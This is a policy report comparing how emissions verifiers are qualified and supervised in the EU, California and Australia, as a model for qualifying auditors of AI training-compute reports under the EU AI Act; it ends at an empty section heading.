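# Competence rules and sector scopes for emissions verifiers as a model for qualifying AI compute auditors

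## What does an emissions verifier do, and what would an AI compute auditor check?

An emissions verifier independently checks a company's greenhouse gas report before a public authority relies on it. In the European Union, only accredited firms may do this work, and each may sign reports only for the kinds of industrial activity it has shown it understands. An AI compute auditor would similarly check the amount of arithmetic that a developer reports having used to train an AI model. Dozens of emissions verifiers work today under a detailed rulebook, while compute auditing is largely a proposal.

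### One year in the EU Emissions Trading System

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has run since 2005. It caps the emissions of power stations, factories, aircraft and, since 2024, ships. Operators must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent in other gases. Allowances have a market price, so an operator saves money on every tonne missing from its report. According to the European Commission's annual carbon market report (2025), power and industrial installations emitted about 1.03 billion tonnes in 2024.

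According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, an operator needs a monitoring plan approved by the competent authority (the national regulator) before monitoring starts. The plan sets out how the operator will determine its emissions, so the operator can't switch to a more flattering method after seeing the results.

During the year, the operator collects data according to the plan. Most operators calculate their emissions rather than measure them at the chimney. For example, if a plant's meters and fuel invoices show that it burned 1,000 terajoules of natural gas, it would report 56,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, using a standard factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule. The European Commission found that only 274 installations, or 3.2%, continuously measured the gases themselves in 2024. For the rest, the accuracy of the reported figure depends on the meters, laboratory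 analyses and spreadsheets used to produce it.

The verifier tests that chain of records. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), usually called the Accreditation and Verification Regulation, or AVR, sets out its duties. Before accepting a client, the verifier must determine whether the job falls within its accreditation, whether it can assemble a competent team and how much time the work needs. It then examines the operator's data and controls and, as a rule, visits the site. Our imaginary gas plant emits more than 25,000 tonnes a year, so the verifier could skip the visit only with the regulator's approval and under set conditions.

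The AVR divides the risk of a wrong opinion into three parts. At the gas plant, the meter may drift (inherent risk), the company's own checks may fail to catch the drift (control risk), and the verifier may miss it too (detection risk). The verifier can do little about the first two except assess them and check more thoroughly where they are high.

The verifier looks for *material misstatements*, which are omissions, misrepresentations or errors large enough to matter, alone or together with others. For an installation the size of the gas plant, the cut-off is 5% of reported emissions, or about 2,800 tonnes. A smaller error can still be material if it could change how the regulator treats the report. The verifier must also report any breach of the monitoring rules it finds, even one in a plan the regulator has approved.

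Finally, the verifier gives an opinion with *reasonable assurance*, which the AVR defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" that the report is free from material misstatement. The verifier states that it did enough work, with enough scepticism, to be confident that no large error remains, but it does not guarantee the number. Operators must correct the errors the verifier finds, and the verifier records any uncorrected ones in the verification report.

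The operator sends both documents to the regulator by 31 March and surrenders its allowances by 30 September. If problems remain open, it must also send the regulator an improvement report, which Ireland's EPA expects by 30 June. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still buy the allowances. If the verifier cannot declare the report satisfactory, the regulator replaces the operator's figure with a conservative estimate. According to the European Commission, regulators in 12 countries made such estimates for 62 installations in the 2024 cycle, in some cases because a report was late and in some cases for earlier years.

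The same report records that operators responsible for over 99% of emissions met their obligations on time. This is good evidence that the compliance system functions, but weaker evidence that the emissions figures are right, since an operator whose report contains an undetected error can still file on time and surrender enough allowances to match the reported figure.

### Checking a report, checking a firm, certifying a person

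Verification, accreditation and certification are easy to mix up, partly because everyday English uses the words almost interchangeably.

*Verification* covers one operator's report for one period. The operator chooses, contracts and pays the verifier, according to the European Commission's quick guide for operators, *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022). The law still requires the verifier to work in the public interest and to be independent of both the operator and the regulator.

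*Accreditation* concerns the firm. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which attests that a verifier meets the harmonised standards and the AVR's own requirements for stated activities. The body's assessors review the firm's procedures, visit its offices and accompany its staff on real site visits as observers. They repeat some of this every year, and a certificate lasts five years at most. The assessors infer from this sample of the firm's people and work whether it can be trusted to check figures such as the gas plant's 56,100 tonnes, but they do not recheck those figures themselves.

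In 2024 there were 94 accredited verifiers for installations and 17 for aircraft operators. A certificate from one country is valid in the others, and six countries had only foreign verifiers. National bodies suspended one verifier that year, cut the scope of two and withdrew no accreditations. The European Commission takes the low number of sanctions as a sign that verifiers comply well. That may be true, but light supervision would also result in few sanctions.

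Under the AVR, *certification* replaces accreditation when the verifier is an individual rather than a company. A national certification authority would certify that person against the same requirements that a firm has to meet. When the European Commission published its guide in March 2022, no member state had set up a structure for this. Where the verifier is a firm, it has to make sure that its auditors are competent, and the accreditation body checks how well it does so. The EU system does not depend on employees holding personal licences, which is what most people would understand by "certified auditor".

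The emissions system assesses qualifications mainly at the level of the firm. This matters for AI because the question "who is qualified to audit compute?" sounds like it is about individuals and their degrees and exams.

The rules are still changing. The European Commission amended the AVR in June 2025, partly to cover reports on aviation's effects beyond carbon dioxide. On 17 July 2026 it proposed a further revision of the trading system, along with a separate proposal on monitoring and verifying shipping emissions.

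### Training compute and why governments ask for it

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations that adjust its internal values, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP is an amount, like litres of fuel, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed at which a chip works. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for this arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

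The EU has set a legal threshold at 10^25 operations. Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would together reach it in about 29 days.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons to count operations even though the worry is about what a model can do. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold mostly catches companies that can afford to comply. Outsiders can in principle check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips.

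The proxy is rough, as Erben and colleagues concede. Algorithms keep improving, so the same compute produces more capable models. Developers also improve models in ways that a count of the initial training run misses, such as letting a model compute for longer when it answers, or training it on text that another model wrote. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. An auditor could confirm that a compute figure is accurate and still know little about how dangerous the model is. An emissions verifier doesn't have this problem, because the law limits tonnes of carbon dioxide directly.

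### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer may challenge this presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not pose such risks.

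Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. Erben and colleagues propose that the duty arise even earlier, when a developer commits resources to the main training run. Article 55 also obliges the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

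Article 53 and Annex XI require developers of general-purpose models, including many below the threshold, to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Some open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. This documentation is the closest equivalent to an operator's emissions report, but the developer does not have to get it verified.

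Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market by that date. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also describes the 2026 amendments to the Act, which concern other parts of the law: they postpone rules for high-risk AI systems and add a prohibition. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

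### Who checks the figures now

For now, the developer calculates its own training compute, and the AI Office may ask about it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties. Asking a developer for information is a weaker check than recalculating its FLOP count from cluster logs, and the office does not appear to have published any such recalculation.

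The office would also have few people to do one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. They work mainly on what models can do. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This is a broad task, and the Act sets general requirements for it, namely expertise in AI and independence from developers. No scheme in the EU or elsewhere appears to accredit firms or certify individuals specifically to check training compute.

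Like an emissions verifier, an AI compute auditor would start from the developer's stated method and trace the reported total back to its sources: how many accelerators ran, of what type, for how long, and at what share of their top speed. A second calculation, based on the size of the model and the amount of training data, should give a similar total. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two approaches as one possible way to verify a declared figure.

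The auditor would also have to decide what belongs in the total. The Act uses the word "cumulative", and the study suggests counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. Emissions verifiers face a similar problem, since a fuel line missing from the monitoring plan can distort a report more than a badly calibrated meter can. An undeclared training run is harder to find. To detect one, Erben and colleagues look to whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters, which both go well beyond checking one company's report.

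The two jobs are similar in the ways that matter for auditor qualifications. In both, a company calculates the quantity from its own plant's operating records rather than reading it off a single instrument. An outsider needs technical knowledge to judge the company's choices of method, and the company has an interest in the result. However, an ETS operator gains a little from every tonne it leaves out, while a developer gains most from an understatement when its true figure is just above 10^25 and hardly anything when it is far above. An auditor could therefore reasonably spend most effort on models near that threshold.

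The larger difference is legal. If an emissions report lacks a satisfactory opinion from the verifier, the regulator replaces the operator's number with its own conservative estimate. The AI Act has no equivalent step for training compute, so the developer's figure stands unless the AI Office decides to question it.

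## Who does what in an emissions verification team?

The verifier is a firm, and the people it assigns to a verification fill four roles. Auditors test the data. A lead auditor directs them and is responsible for the result. Technical experts help with subjects the auditors don't know well enough, and an independent reviewer checks the finished file before the firm issues its report. One person can make up the whole team, but nobody may review their own work, so a verification needs at least two people.

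Articles 25 and 37 to 40 of the European Commission's AVR set the requirements for each role. The Commission's guidance note II.7, from September 2012, describes the tasks in more detail but is not legally binding. It covers the AVR's predecessor, so its article numbers on competence are one lower than today's (Article 38, on reviewers, is now Article 39). The rules on review have hardly changed since then. *Chapter II Verification* of the older regulation described the independent review in almost the same words as the AVR does.

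| Role | Main tasks | Required knowledge | Authority | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Confirms the scope with the operator, tests the data, helps to write the file and report | Law, data auditing and the sector's monitoring methods | Works through data problems, but the lead auditor has the final say on the plan | Lead auditor |
| Lead auditor | Analyses risks, writes the plan, assigns tasks, runs the site visit | Everything an auditor needs, plus demonstrated competence to lead | Directs the team and decides when it needs an expert | The verifier |
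| Technical expert | Carries out specified tasks on one subject | Expertise in that subject, with a sufficient understanding of law and auditing | Advises only | Lead auditor or independent reviewer |
| Independent reviewer | Checks the whole file and the draft report | Everything a lead auditor needs, plus the ability to follow data trails and challenge gaps | Can reject the file and the draft | The verifier |

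### Auditors and lead auditors

An auditor has to know the trading system's rules, including those of the country where the verification takes place. The AVR also requires knowledge and experience of data auditing, which includes judging whether an error is material, choosing samples and assessing IT systems. According to the European Commission's note, an auditor should be able to tell facts from inferences, question the operator's assumptions and stay alert to false information.

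A financial auditor would recognise most of that list but would probably lack knowledge and experience of how a particular industry monitors its emissions. The AVR requires both of every auditor working in that industry.

A lead auditor needs all of this and must also have shown that they can lead a team. At the start of the job, the lead auditor studies the site, its equipment and its monitoring plan, works out where errors are most likely, and decides what the team will test. If an auditor later finds a reason to change the plan, the lead auditor decides whether to do so. The verification report must name the lead auditor and the reviewer, along with any auditors and experts who took part.

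A lead auditor who verifies the same installation for five years in a row must then stop verifying it for three years. The rule doesn't cover the other auditors or the reviewer, so a firm can keep people who know the plant well, though they may also have grown used to the operator's explanations. The AVR addresses this only in general terms, by requiring a firm that returns to the same client to consider the risk to its impartiality and take steps to reduce it.

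### Why a technical expert needs less law

The expert's subject can be an industrial process, an IT system, a language or a type of measuring equipment. Experts must know that subject well enough to support the auditors, but under the AVR they need only "a sufficient understanding" of the law, data auditing and verification work. *Chapter III Requirements for Verifiers*, part of the shipping rules that the UK kept after leaving the EU, sets the same standard.

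The lower requirement makes it easier to find experts. Someone who has spent twenty years servicing gas analysers is useful for that experience. If the law also required them to qualify as an auditor, many such people would not do it for a few days' work a year.

Technical experts still need some grasp of auditing. A calibration specialist might regard a 3% drift in a meter as normal wear and not mention it, even though it could combine with other errors to push the report's total error over the 5% cut-off. An expert who doesn't know how auditors use evidence might also give a verbal assurance that nobody can check afterwards.

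In return for the lighter requirement, the expert has little authority. The lead auditor decides what the expert does, for how long, and how to follow up on the expert's findings. When an expert supports the reviewer, the reviewer makes these decisions.

The lead auditor is therefore responsible for technical judgements that they may be unable to make themselves. Compute auditors would have the same problem. The AVR reduces it by requiring lead auditors to have sector knowledge. A lead auditor who understands nitric acid production may not be able to calibrate an analyser, but should be able to tell whether the expert's explanation fits the rest of the evidence.

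### Sector knowledge belongs to the team

At least one person in the team must have the technical competence to assess how the installation being verified monitors its emissions. This requirement overlaps with the sector experience that each auditor needs, but it depends on what the installation does. For example, a chemical site may make ammonia and nitric acid and also burn gas for heat. The firm must check that its team can assess all of these activities, but different people can cover different ones.

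According to the European Commission's note, the team should be able to use this knowledge to understand which operations affect emissions, where the installation's boundary lies and whether the monitoring plan has left out a source. A team without sector knowledge could confirm that every figure in a spreadsheet matches a meter and still overlook a vent that has no meter.

The team can also rely on a single member for other skills. Someone in the team must be able to communicate in the language the country requires for the verification. The note allows a firm to hire an interpreter for this if the firm takes responsibility for the translation. When the team checks data that determine how many free allowances an operator receives, it must also include someone who understands those data.

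If a verification team has only one person, that person must meet the requirements for both auditors and lead auditors, understand the technical side of the installation and have the necessary language skills. This is realistic for a site with a few gas boilers, but few people could do it for a large chemical complex.

### A reviewer who can overrule the team

The independent reviewer examines the complete verification, from the first risk analysis to the draft report. They read the file and check whether the team followed the rules, used sound judgement and collected enough evidence for its opinion. They don't normally repeat the team's tests.

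Under the AVR, the reviewer must not have carried out any of the work under review. The ISO standard *Environmental information* (2023), known as ISO 14066, explains such rules by listing "self-review" among the threats to impartiality, along with becoming too familiar with the client. A reviewer who never negotiated with the plant manager or spent a week on the site has less reason to defend the team's conclusions.

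The AVR also requires the reviewer to be as competent as a lead auditor, because much of what they review is the lead auditor's work: the choice of risks, the plan and the decision that the evidence is sufficient. A junior colleague would also find it hard to tell an experienced lead auditor that the file isn't good enough, although the regulation does not mention this reason.

The reviewer's power to reject a file has a fairly weak legal basis. Article 39 gives the reviewer "appropriate authority to review" the draft and the file, but the power to "reject them as unsound if necessary" appears only in the European Commission's non-binding note. However, Article 25 requires the person who signs the report on the firm's behalf to rely on both the reviewer's conclusions and the evidence in the file. A firm that issued a report over its reviewer's objection would therefore struggle to show that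 it had complied.

According to the note, the firm must appoint another reviewer if someone threatens the first one's authority or compromises their objectivity. This rule protects the review from a reviewer who has given in to pressure, but a firm could also use it as an excuse to replace a stubborn one.

"Independent" here means independent of the team. The reviewer works for the same firm as the team, and the operator pays that firm. The AVR forbids the firm from outsourcing the review to another company, but it appears to let the firm contract an individual reviewer if the firm takes full responsibility for the work.

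### A worked example: a nitric acid plant

Nitric acid plants pass ammonia and air over a hot catalyst. This also produces some nitrous oxide (N2O), and one tonne of N2O warms the climate about as much as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many plants therefore use a second catalyst to destroy most of it. In this example, an analyser in the operator's stack continuously measures the concentration of the remaining N2O. Multiplying the concentration by the gas flow gives the emissions for each hour.

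Suppose the analyser normally reads 200 milligrams of N2O per cubic metre and 100,000 cubic metres of gas leave the stack every hour. The plant then emits 20 kilograms of N2O an hour, or 160 tonnes over 8,000 operating hours. This is equivalent to 42,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Suppose the second catalyst fails for 72 hours. The concentration rises to 2,000 milligrams, but the analyser cannot read above 400, so it records 40 kilograms an hour when the plant is emitting 200. The annual report therefore omits about 11.5 tonnes of N2O, or 3,050 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This is 7% of the reported total, so the misstatement is material.

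**Planning.** The lead auditor reads the monitoring plan and sees that the reported figure depends on one analyser and one catalyst. They treat catalyst failures as a high risk and plan to examine the data from every hour the catalyst was not working. They also decide that the team needs a gas analyser expert, and bring one to the site visit.

**Testing.** An auditor traces the hourly readings from the analyser to the annual total and finds that the recorded concentration stayed at exactly 400 for three days. The AVR also requires a check of measured emissions against the operator's own calculations, which should show a gap for the same period. After inspecting the analyser and its calibration records, the expert explains that 400 is the top of its range, so the constant reading doesn't show that emissions were steady. The auditor also examines how the operator filled in any missing hours,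 because the method must not understate emissions.

The expert reports this to the lead auditor, who asks the operator to correct the figure. The analyser did not capture the true concentration, so the operator has to calculate the correction. The European Commission's note lists calculation methods for such temporary failures among the things a team should understand at this kind of plant.

The reviewer checks whether the risk analysis includes the catalyst failure, whether the team examined the right hours and whether the evidence supports the corrected figure. If the reviewer understands the data trail but can't judge whether the calculation is chemically reasonable, the firm must get support from a technical expert under Article 40. The expert works under the reviewer's direction.

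Article 40 does not expressly require this expert to be different from the one who advised the team. If it is the same person, they will be checking their own advice, which the separation between team and reviewer should prevent. A careful firm would find someone else, but that may be difficult in a field with few specialists.

If the reviewer is not satisfied, the lead auditor has to find more evidence or change the draft. The reviewer must also check any later change to the report. An authorised person signs it for the firm only after this review is complete.

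### What happens when the reviewer's standard is lower?

Nitric acid plants outside the EU now face similar checks if they export there. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on certain imports, and when an importer uses a plant's actual emissions figures, a verifier must check them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets the rules for these verifiers and has applied since 1 January 2026. It is based largely on the AVR but changes some of the roles. ISO 14066, which teams can use for many kinds of environmental reports, divides the skills differently from both.

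| Requirement | AVR | CBAM rules | ISO 14066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lead auditor needs beyond an auditor's competence | Demonstrated competence to lead a team | Effective English | Skill in judging the team, risks, resources and conclusions |
| What a reviewer needs | A lead auditor's competence | An auditor's competence and effective English | A team leader's skills and the team's knowledge, except of calibration |
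| Who must understand the specific plant | At least one team member | At least one auditor | The team collectively |
| What an expert must know about law and auditing | Enough to support the team | Enough to support the team | No set minimum |

The CBAM rules lower the reviewer's standard from lead auditor to auditor, but they also drop the requirement that lead auditors show they can lead, so reviewers and lead auditors remain formally equal. As under the AVR, the reviewer must still be able to follow data trails and challenge contradictory information.

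Unlike the AVR, whose language rules cover only the team, CBAM requires reviewers to be able to communicate effectively in English. The regulation's recitals don't explain why, but a common language would help when the plant, the verifier and the accreditation body may be in three different countries. One auditor must also be able to read the operator's own documents. A reviewer who can't read them will depend on that auditor's translations, however good the reviewer's English is.

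Lowering the standard allows more people to work as reviewers, which should make reviews cheaper and quicker to arrange. The European Commission said it opened accreditation to firms outside the EU to attract more applicants and lower those firms' costs. A lower standard for reviewers serves the same purpose, whether or not the Commission intended it to. It can also be justified on the merits, because reading a file critically and managing a team are different skills.

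The CBAM rules require an auditor to understand the plant, whereas under the AVR a technical expert could be the only team member who did. But the CBAM rules put experts under "the CBAM auditors" or the reviewer without naming the lead auditor, which makes it less clear who is responsible for bad advice.

ISO's standard expects the reviewer to have the skills of a team leader but not to know about calibration procedures, and it allows several people to share the review. In the nitric acid example, a reviewer with no knowledge of calibration might see a valid certificate for the analyser and not ask what happened when the concentration went above its range. A second reviewer could supply that knowledge if the firm realised it was missing. The standard's requirements add to those of any particular scheme, so a firm in the EU ETS cannot use them to avoid the AVR's stricter rules.

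Nobody can yet tell from results whether the CBAM approach works worse, because the first reports cover emissions from 2026. Firms may also ask more of their reviewers than the regulation does, since they have to write their own competence criteria for each role and can require experience as a lead auditor.

Where they don't, the main risk is that the reviewer will miss a gap in the team's plan. An ordinary auditor who knows the sector could notice a reading stuck at 400 as well as a lead auditor could. But if the team never planned to look at the hours when the catalyst failed, the file may contain no such reading. The reviewer then has to notice that a test is missing, and people who have planned verifications themselves are more likely to do so.

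## How is a verifier's competence established and tested?

In the EU, a verifier tests its own staff under the supervision of the national accreditation body. In California and Australia, regulators approve individual auditors, and California's regulator also approves firms.

### How a firm tests its own staff

Article 36 of the AVR requires every verifier to run a "competence process". As part of it, the verifier writes down general criteria for everyone who works on verifications and further criteria for each of the four roles. The criteria for each role must also be specific to each activity group, so a verifier that covers both oil refineries and nitric acid plants needs separate auditor criteria for each.

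The AVR sets no minimum years of experience, number of audits or exam mark, so the firm has to turn the regulation's general requirements into criteria it can test.

Suppose a firm wants to qualify an experienced financial auditor to work on nitric acid plants, like the one whose catalyst failed for 72 hours. The European Commission's note on competence lists what a team at such a plant should understand, including techniques that can measure N2O both when the plant is destroying it and when it is not. The firm might therefore require the auditor to explain what an analyser records when N2O exceeds its measuring range, and to find the affected hours in a year of data. It could then send the auditor on a course, set a written test and have them work on two verifications under supervision.

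Under the AVR, a "sufficiently competent evaluator" must also watch every auditor and lead auditor at work on a client's site. At the nitric acid plant, the evaluator could see whether the new auditor asks when the catalyst last failed or accepts the plant manager's account without looking at the data. If the auditor does not meet the criteria, the firm must arrange more training or supervised work and keep monitoring them until they do.

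The AVR requires firms to monitor their staff "regularly" but doesn't define how often. The national accreditation bodies set the intervals in a common document usually called EA-6/03, European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022). It requires a firm to check the performance of everyone involved in verifications each year and to repeat the on-site observation at least every three years. An auditor does not count as competent until an evaluator has observed them. Technical experts also need an initial on-site observation, which goes further than the AVR. The evaluator must be at least as competent as a lead auditor and know the firm's own evaluation process well.

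This edition of EA-6/03 dates from June 2022. According to its foreword, another revision was planned for that year to align it with newer ISO standards, but it is unclear whether that revision appeared. The Commission has since amended the AVR, and firms must follow the AVR where the two differ.

The firm records the result for each person and each activity group, and EA-6/03 also expects it to record any restrictions. Our financial auditor might be allowed to verify nitric acid plants only with an analyser expert on the team, or only if a colleague approves the work at set stages. The firm can then use someone who is good at most of the job and make sure another person covers the rest.

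The obvious weakness is that the firm judges its own staff. It can't accept a client without competent staff, so it has a commercial reason to judge them competent. The AVR does not require the evaluator to come from outside the firm, and in many firms the evaluator will be a colleague who also wants the work to get done.

### Why experience and exams are not enough

The guidance document EA-6/03 warns that experience, qualifications and training "do not by themselves demonstrate that an individual is competent". They are ways someone might become competent, and a firm can sensibly require them before it considers a candidate. The European Commission's guidance note gives much the same warning and adds that they may satisfy only part of the requirements.

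Neither document argues the point at length, but it follows from the AVR's definition of competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills. An exam can show that an auditor knows about the 5% cut-off for material errors, but not that they would stop at the three days in 8,000 hourly readings when the concentration was exactly 400. Years of experience don't establish this ability either, because an auditor may have spent them accepting operators' explanations without checking them.

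Each person must demonstrate to an evaluator that they meet the competence criteria, and EA-6/03 requires the firm to keep records of how they did so. Under the Commission's note, firms should also combine several methods, such as tests, mentoring, observation and reviews of past work. Combining methods helps because tests can cover rare situations that an evaluator is unlikely to see on a particular site, but evaluators need observation to assess behaviour that a test can't reproduce.

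Observation is a limited test because auditors who know that an evaluator is watching will probably be more careful than usual. If the plant has had an uneventful year, the evaluator also learns only that the auditor can complete a routine verification. A firm could address this by giving candidates an old file with a known error and seeing whether they find it, although neither document calls for this.

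### What the accreditation body examines

A firm applying for accreditation must submit its competence criteria and evaluation results to the national accreditation body. The body's assessors then visit the firm's offices, where they can interview staff and read the records behind individual decisions. In our example, they could check whether an evaluator watched the new auditor at a plant, and what the firm did if the result was poor.

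Assessors also review files from past work. According to EA-6/03, a file review should cover all the internal documentation of one past verification, including the competence records of the people who worked on it. The AVR requires firms to write their files so that an accreditation body can judge the work from them. Since the team usually didn't know that assessors would choose that job, the file probably shows how the firm normally works.

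But a file contains only what the team wrote down. If nobody noticed an unmetered vent, it won't be in the file. This is one reason assessors also accompany the firm's staff on site visits, a practice accreditation bodies call witnessing. An assessor who knows the industry may spot the vent and see that the auditor missed it.

Assessors need the client's cooperation to witness a verification, so the law requires the verifier's contract to oblige the operator to let them attend, according to the European Commission's quick guide. The verifier must also send the accreditation body its planned verifications by 15 November each year, and the body uses them to draw up its work programme. The verifier therefore can't simply invite the assessors to its easiest job, although its staff will still know they are being observed.

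Witnessing is most useful for testing auditors, who do much of their work on site. A site visit reveals little about reviewers, who work by reading files, and the AVR's rule on observation by an evaluator does not cover them. A better test for reviewers is whether the file shows that they asked hard questions and got answers.

The AVR also sets competence requirements for assessors. At least one person on the assessment team must know how operators in the relevant activity group monitor their emissions. Auditors need both knowledge and experience of data auditing, but an assessor needs only training in it or access to someone who knows it. An assessor may therefore have done less auditing than the auditor they are watching.

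The first yearly check must take place within 12 months of accreditation. EA-6/03 sets out how to spread witnessing across a firm's activity groups. It also allows an accreditation body to accredit a firm that has no clients yet and witness its first verifications later.

If assessors find a problem, the firm must correct it by a deadline, and the accreditation body may ask for evidence or visit again. For a serious breach or repeated failures, the body must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope. It must withdraw the accreditation if the firm does not fix the cause of a suspension or deliberately gives false information, or if a senior manager or member of the firm's verification staff is found guilty of fraud.

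Operators and regulators can also draw attention to poor work by complaining to the accreditation body, which has three months to respond. Regulators are probably the better source of such complaints, because an operator may complain about a slow or rude verifier but has little reason to report one that missed an error in the operator's favour.

### California approves both firms and people

California has required companies to have their greenhouse gas reports verified since 2010. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which receives the reports, accredits both the firms that check them and the individuals who work for those firms. California calls the individual a "verifier" and the firm a "verification body". A "lead verifier" does the job of a lead auditor in the EU.

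Section 95132 of Title 17 of the California Code of Regulations sets the requirements for both. CARB (2024) applied the rules for firms when it accredited a consultancy under the state's separate programme for transport fuels. The consultancy needed at least two accredited lead verifiers, at least five full-time employees, and policies to prevent conflicts of interest.

CARB accredits individuals through a separate process. It first screens applicants for education and professional experience, then requires those it accepts to take its training. Accredited individuals can later apply to become lead verifiers or to add sector accreditations. Trinity Consultants, which sells verification services, lists four sector accreditations in its *California Third-Party Verification Services* (2025): general, oil and gas, process, and transaction. CARB issues lead verifier accreditations by name. In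 *Executive Order H-24-145*, for example, it found that one person met the requirements and accredited her.

Accredited individuals must still work under an accredited firm. According to CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting*, they may join a firm's teams as subcontractors instead of employees. A firm that needs someone for an oil and gas client can therefore search a public list of people the regulator has already approved.

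Individuals must apply for reaccreditation every three years. CARB also runs a programme to oversee how well firms and individuals perform. Since CARB receives the emissions reports, it may notice that reports checked by one person keep needing corrections. In the EU, the regulator sees the reports and the accreditation body supervises the verifiers, so the two have to exchange information to notice the same pattern.

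The drawback of this system is that new verifiers may have to wait a long time for training. CARB held accreditation training for this programme in November 2020 and February 2024, and plans the next course for February 2027. Someone who changed careers in March 2024 would have to wait almost three years. A European firm can qualify a new auditor as soon as it has a suitable evaluator and a site to visit.

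### Australia registers only people

Australia's Clean Energy Regulator keeps a public register of greenhouse and energy auditors. It registers only individuals, not firms or teams, and warns auditors that registration is not a qualification. Auditors may not use invented titles such as "NGER auditor" (after the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act), and applicants may not advertise that their registration is in progress.

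The register has two categories of auditor. According to ABLIS, an Australian government information service on business licences, a Category 2 auditor must lead every audit. Category 1 auditors can carry out voluntary audits, and verification audits when no Category 2 auditor is available. The regulator no longer accepts new applications for Category 1, so anyone joining the register now must qualify to lead audits. The law requires only the team leader to be on the register, although other team members must also meet requirements.

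The requirements for Category 2 come from the Clean Energy Regulator's *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (Auditor Registration) Instrument 2025* and its underlying regulations.

| Subject | What a Category 2 applicant needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Education | A relevant degree from a recognised university, or an equivalent | Proof of the degree |
| Audit experience | At least 1,000 hours of auditing and writing audit reports, on five or more audits of listed kinds | Written statement with supporting documents |
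| Leadership experience | At least 700 hours leading or supervising teams with three or more other members | Written statement with supporting documents, plus a referee's report for each audit the applicant supervised |
| Knowledge of auditing | Training, with ten audits in the previous five years as another accepted form of proof | List of courses or audits |
| Knowledge of leadership and assurance | Registration as a company auditor, an approved course, or another route the regulator accepts | Written statement with evidence |
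| Knowledge of the law | Familiarity with listed parts of the legislation for each scheme the applicant wants to audit | Account of relevant training and past work |

Applicants must also provide referees and be "fit and proper" persons, which involves a police check. The Clean Energy Regulator charges no application fee and takes about eight weeks to decide.

The 2025 instrument was due to take effect only once some related regulations did, but that condition makes little difference to the thresholds. According to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Explanatory Statement, National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (Auditor Registration) Instrument 2025* (2025), the instrument keeps the 2019 version's requirements for existing schemes and adds knowledge requirements for two new ones.

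An applicant working 37.5 hours a week on qualifying audits could complete 1,000 hours in about six months and 700 hours in a little over four. The wording also appears to let an applicant count time spent leading audits towards both totals. But auditors rarely spend every week on qualifying audits, so most applicants will have needed several years to collect the hours.

Australia relies on kinds of evidence that are insufficient by themselves under the European documents. An applicant can join the register with a degree, courses, hours and references, without anyone from the regulator having watched them work. Under an arrangement with CPA Australia, an accountancy body, an engineer or other non-accountant can fully meet the requirement for knowledge of auditing, assurance and team leadership by passing the body's advanced course in audit and assurance.

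The 2025 instrument requires knowledge of legislation, auditing and leadership, but no experience with refineries, steelworks or any other kind of plant. The team leader must ensure that the team as a whole has the necessary skills. In the nitric acid example, an Australian leader with no background in chemistry could meet every threshold in the table. Whether anyone on the team understood the analyser would depend on that leader's judgement.

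The regulator does more to test performance after registration. Every three years, a Category 2 auditor must lead at least one audit and do further audit work, such as reviewing six audits or spending 60 hours on at least two audit teams. They must also complete 112 hours of professional development in the same period. They report on both every year, and the regulator usually reviews their registration every three years.

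Independent inspectors can examine an audit up to five years after it ends. According to the Clean Energy Regulator, an on-site inspection usually takes two to three days, and inspectors have full access to the auditor's files. An auditor who relied on supervisory work to show leadership experience will be inspected after leading at least one audit. This is sensible because that auditor may never have had the final say before. After an inspection, the regulator can require the auditor to complete training, bar them from particular schemes, or suspend or deregister them.

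These inspections resemble European file reviews and have the same limitation. Inspectors visit the auditor's premises, where they can see what the auditor recorded but not how the auditor behaved at the client's plant.

### Should a regulator approve firms or people?

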